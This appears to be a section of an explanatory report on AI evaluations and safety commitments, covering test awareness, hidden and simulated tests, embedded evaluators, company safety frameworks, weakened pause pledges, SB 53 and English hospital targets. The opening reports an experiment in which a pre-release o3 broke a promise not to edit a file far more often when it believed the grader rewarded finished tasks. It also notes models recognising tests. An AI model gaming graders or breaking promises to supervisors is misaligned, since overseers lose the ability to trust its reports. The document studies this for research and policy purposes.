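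Apollo Research and OpenAI tested more directly whether a model follows the grader or the people it works for. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the method. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finished tasks. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, but the task turned out to be impossible without editing it.

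A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If it had mainly been following the leaders' wishes, the pattern should have been reversed. This was not the released version, and o3 is now old. Still, the experiment suggests a form of Goodhart's law in which the model itself pursues the score, even if everyone at the company wants the behaviour the score is meant to measure.

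### Hidden questions and realistic tests

The simplest defence against training for a test is to keep the questions secret. FORTRESS has published only 500 of its 1,010 prompts, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Rankings of ability have also come to rely more on private tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that 60% of its Intelligence Index now came from tests with private questions or answers. Less than two weeks later it raised the private share of its Decision Index from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming.

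When test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or their answers correct, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. The questions also aren't fully secret, because testers must send them to a closed model through its developer's service. And hidden questions don't prevent test awareness, since a model can recognise a situation as artificial without having seen it before.

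Making tests more realistic deals with that problem more directly. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that uses real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often the new answers show any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, OpenAI can check these estimates against the model's behaviour in use.

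When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it could barely distinguish these simulations from real conversations, labelling 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It recognised traditional tests, mostly artificial programming tasks, almost every time. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7.

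The method can't replace tests for the worst harms. It misses behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, and requests for help with a biological weapon could easily be rarer than that. It also depends on private conversations that outside researchers don't have. When OpenAI tried a public collection of chats instead, the estimates were still useful, but their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

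OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, which can catch behaviour that no test covered. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned policymakers that such monitoring is improving too slowly to keep up with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### Testers inside the company

Outside testers can check what a company's published scores leave out, if the company gives them access. In November 2026 the research group Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will report to the public as well as to OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether training encourages models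 to undermine human control.

These testers can look at tests that OpenAI never published, which no outside ranking can do. But OpenAI chose them and agreed the terms of their access. Apollo Research has also worked with the company before, which gives it useful knowledge and perhaps a reason to stay on good terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the pilots but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should be able to judge how far to trust a clean result.

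## AI safety commitments with deadlines

AI companies have made promises about how they will act if a future model turns out to be dangerous, and some of those promises had deadlines. In May 2024, sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by February 2025. Most did, and nobody penalised the rest. Several companies have since weakened the most important promise in their frameworks.

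### The Seoul promise

At an AI summit in Seoul, the companies each promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the text. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable without safeguards, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. The companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

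The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The deadline therefore applied to a document rather than a particular level of safety.

Four more companies joined later. The table combines three counts. The first, from September 2024, is in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). The other two are by METR, a research group that tests AI models, and appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which has a count from March 2025, and *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which has a later one.

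| What the company had published | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by September 2024 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Magic |
| Framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI | – |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

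Nine of the original sixteen companies had a finished framework by the deadline or within weeks of it. Without the deadline, some might still have published, but probably not so many at once. Only four companies had frameworks in September 2024, and twelve had at least a draft six months later. More than half of those twelve announced theirs in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

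Progress stopped after the deadline, and METR still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but five companies from other countries had not either. Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Mistral may have a safety framework that the public can't see, because it signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to the regulator. It also told Axios that businesses can build their own safety controls into its models, since anyone can download them (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That is a fair point about how people use the models, but Mistral had still promised to publish a framework.

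xAI was the only company to finish late. It set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version came out in August and promised less than the draft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compared the two. The draft committed xAI to letting outsiders test its safeguards, and the final version did not. Where the draft had xAI notifying law enforcement "immediately", the final version had only "we may notify".

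### A framework is not the same as a kept promise

Counting documents makes the companies look better than judging what is in them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies against each part of the Seoul text just after the deadline. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Even with full compliance, the highest grade the group gave was a B−, for Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group thought even OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds were vague.

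All signatories had agreed to stop developing a model if they couldn't make it safe enough. In March 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in only seven of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting deployment (releasing or using the model) in eight. In its December edition, METR counted eight and nine. The two additions were xAI, which had rewritten its framework, and Nvidia. METR lists no revision for Nvidia, so that increase probably comes from a new reading of the same document.

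Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 51%, so difficulty alone can't explain the low scores. But the study graded only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

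The frameworks were weakest on the parts that would matter most in an emergency. No company scored above 25% for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms that an outsider could check. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" to describe a pause. They also differ in what a company would do after a threshold is crossed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some include deleting the model, while others include only pausing its development.

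### How the pause pledges changed

Four of the largest developers have since rewritten what they promised to do if a model became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do (2026) |
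| OpenAI | To release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to keep developing only those rated "high" or lower (2023) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI may adjust them in response to other developers' models (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | To put a model on hold, or take extra precautions, if it neared a threshold before safeguards were ready (2024) | May weigh how little risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose (2025) |
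| Meta | "We will stop development" if a critical risk can't be mitigated (2025) | A new definition of critical risk and, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, a weaker pledge to pause (2026) |

Anthropic justified its change by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

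The old pledge had an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from the earlier policy that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equally strong ones, because the added risk "would be small". Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act.

OpenAI's clause rests on similar reasoning. Strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if another company has already released a dangerous model without them. Under the clause, OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's leaders can still overrule the internal group that advises them on safety.

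Google DeepMind has argued that safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for many of the changes in the 2025 revision of its safety framework. One threshold in the earlier version was the ability to speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The revision kept "substantially" but dropped the numeric example, so it is harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

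Meta's reasons are less clear, and not every change weakened its framework. Its first version applied the critical level only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The 2026 version also covers cases where further development could contribute substantially to one, so it should apply to more models. The reviewers objected that some thresholds were undisclosed and that the board had no power over release decisions.

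The main objection to all these changes is that promises which depend on competitors can weaken every company's safeguards. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99, 95 and 80 out of 100 dangerous requests. If each company may match the weakest, all three can end up at 80 without breaking their own rules. If the weakest then drops to 60, the others can too. OpenAI's third condition slows this decline, because OpenAI would have to stay above the weakest company, but doesn't prevent it.

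The companies' reply deserves some weight. Their Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage, and one company pausing alone might well achieve little. But the companies already had competitors when they made the pledges, and a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. Anthropic did at least follow the Seoul rule about giving reasons. Google DeepMind and xAI have a weaker case because they changed their wording without clearly explaining why.

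In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that such a pause would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms each could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

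### Duties with dates

Governments have begun to turn parts of these promises into law. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The strictest duties cover the most powerful models. Companies must show that they comply, either by signing a code of practice or in some other way. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

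| Scheme | What is due, and when | Who receives it | Is it public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A framework, reviewed yearly; a safety report on each model, normally by its release; first reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries only, where needed to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
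| California, SB 53 | A framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The public for frameworks and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Frameworks and model reports, with some deletions allowed | $1 million per violation |
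| New York, RAISE Act | A framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | The public for frameworks; a state office for incidents | Frameworks | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | None, since it is voluntary |

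For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation. But the American laws make more of the material public. Under California's law, researchers can read a company's whole framework, apart from any redactions, while under the EU's rules they may get only a summary.

SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't stop a developer from weakening its framework.

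That rule may not cover every promise a company makes. Anthropic has one document for legal compliance and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for the most extreme risks. The pause pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under SB 53, Anthropic could rewrite the pledge without being required to explain why. It explained its 2026 change voluntarily.

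President Trump and the companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to the year-end date: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both dates were still ahead then. The accord could let outside auditors see things that no framework discloses, but its value to the public depends on what the auditors are allowed to report.

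In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary process for vetting advanced models before release, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no plans to publish the details. If the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has met it.

### Numbers without dates, and dates without numbers

Unlike the education benchmarks, none of these schemes sets a numeric safety outcome to reach by a fixed date. Their deadlines apply to documents, teams, audits and reports, so a company can meet every one and still release a more dangerous model than it did the year before.

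SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These numbers determine which risks the law covers and don't set a target for companies to meet. The EU's code asks companies for measurable risk levels but lets them propose their own.

xAI's framework comes closest to a numeric target. Its August 2025 version requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and to lie in less than half of cases on a test of honesty. The limits apply when xAI decides whether to release a model, so they have no deadline. The second is also very loose, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

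A limit that applies at release makes more sense for AI than a target with a distant deadline. If a company had until 2030 to make its models refuse weapons requests, it could release unsafe models until then. But a release limit protects people only if the company can't change it just before a release. An advantage of a dated target is that outsiders can compare the result with a number set years earlier.

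### What penalties did in English hospitals

The education benchmarks carried no penalty, so they can't show what happens when missing a number has consequences. English hospitals provide evidence of that. In the early 2000s the government set them targets with both numbers and dates. For example, by the end of 2004 almost all emergency patients were to be treated, admitted or sent home within four hours, and by the end of 2005 nobody was to wait more than six months for hospital admission for planned treatment.

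The government also published a yearly rating for each hospital organisation, from zero to three stars. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that newspapers named the worst performers and that managers who missed important targets could lose their jobs. In the first year, six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals got no stars lost their jobs.

In England, the share of emergency patients who waited more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in early 2004. Health spending was also rising fast, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the targets worked. Scotland's health service also received more money but did not punish managers in the same way. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) found that long waits for planned treatment fell more in England than in Scotland, with no sign that English hospitals had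 neglected other care to achieve this.

Bevan and Hood also found widespread gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because the four-hour target was timed from when patients entered the hospital. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to meet an eight-minute target. Hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been. Patients may misremember how long they waited, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

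In the worst case, an eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

Later research suggests that the four-hour target did more good than harm. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) compared patients' actual waits with the waits they would have expected without the target. The target shortened waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also admitted more people to hospital, perhaps partly to meet the target, and the extra admissions cost money. But deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%, probably because they received treatment sooner.

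The improvement didn't last. The government lowered the standard from 98% of patients to 95% in 2010, and English hospitals have not met the lower standard since 2015. Targets and penalties can make managers try harder, but hospitals also need enough beds and staff to meet growing demand.

The penalties in England applied to a target that the government had set. A hospital could cheat to meet the four-hour limit, but it couldn't raise the limit to six. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking a framework it wrote itself, so it can avoid fines most easily by promising less. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. SB 53 probably doesn't explain why xAI replaced "would" with "may", since xAI did so a month before California's governor signed the law, but it gives other companies a reason to make the same change.
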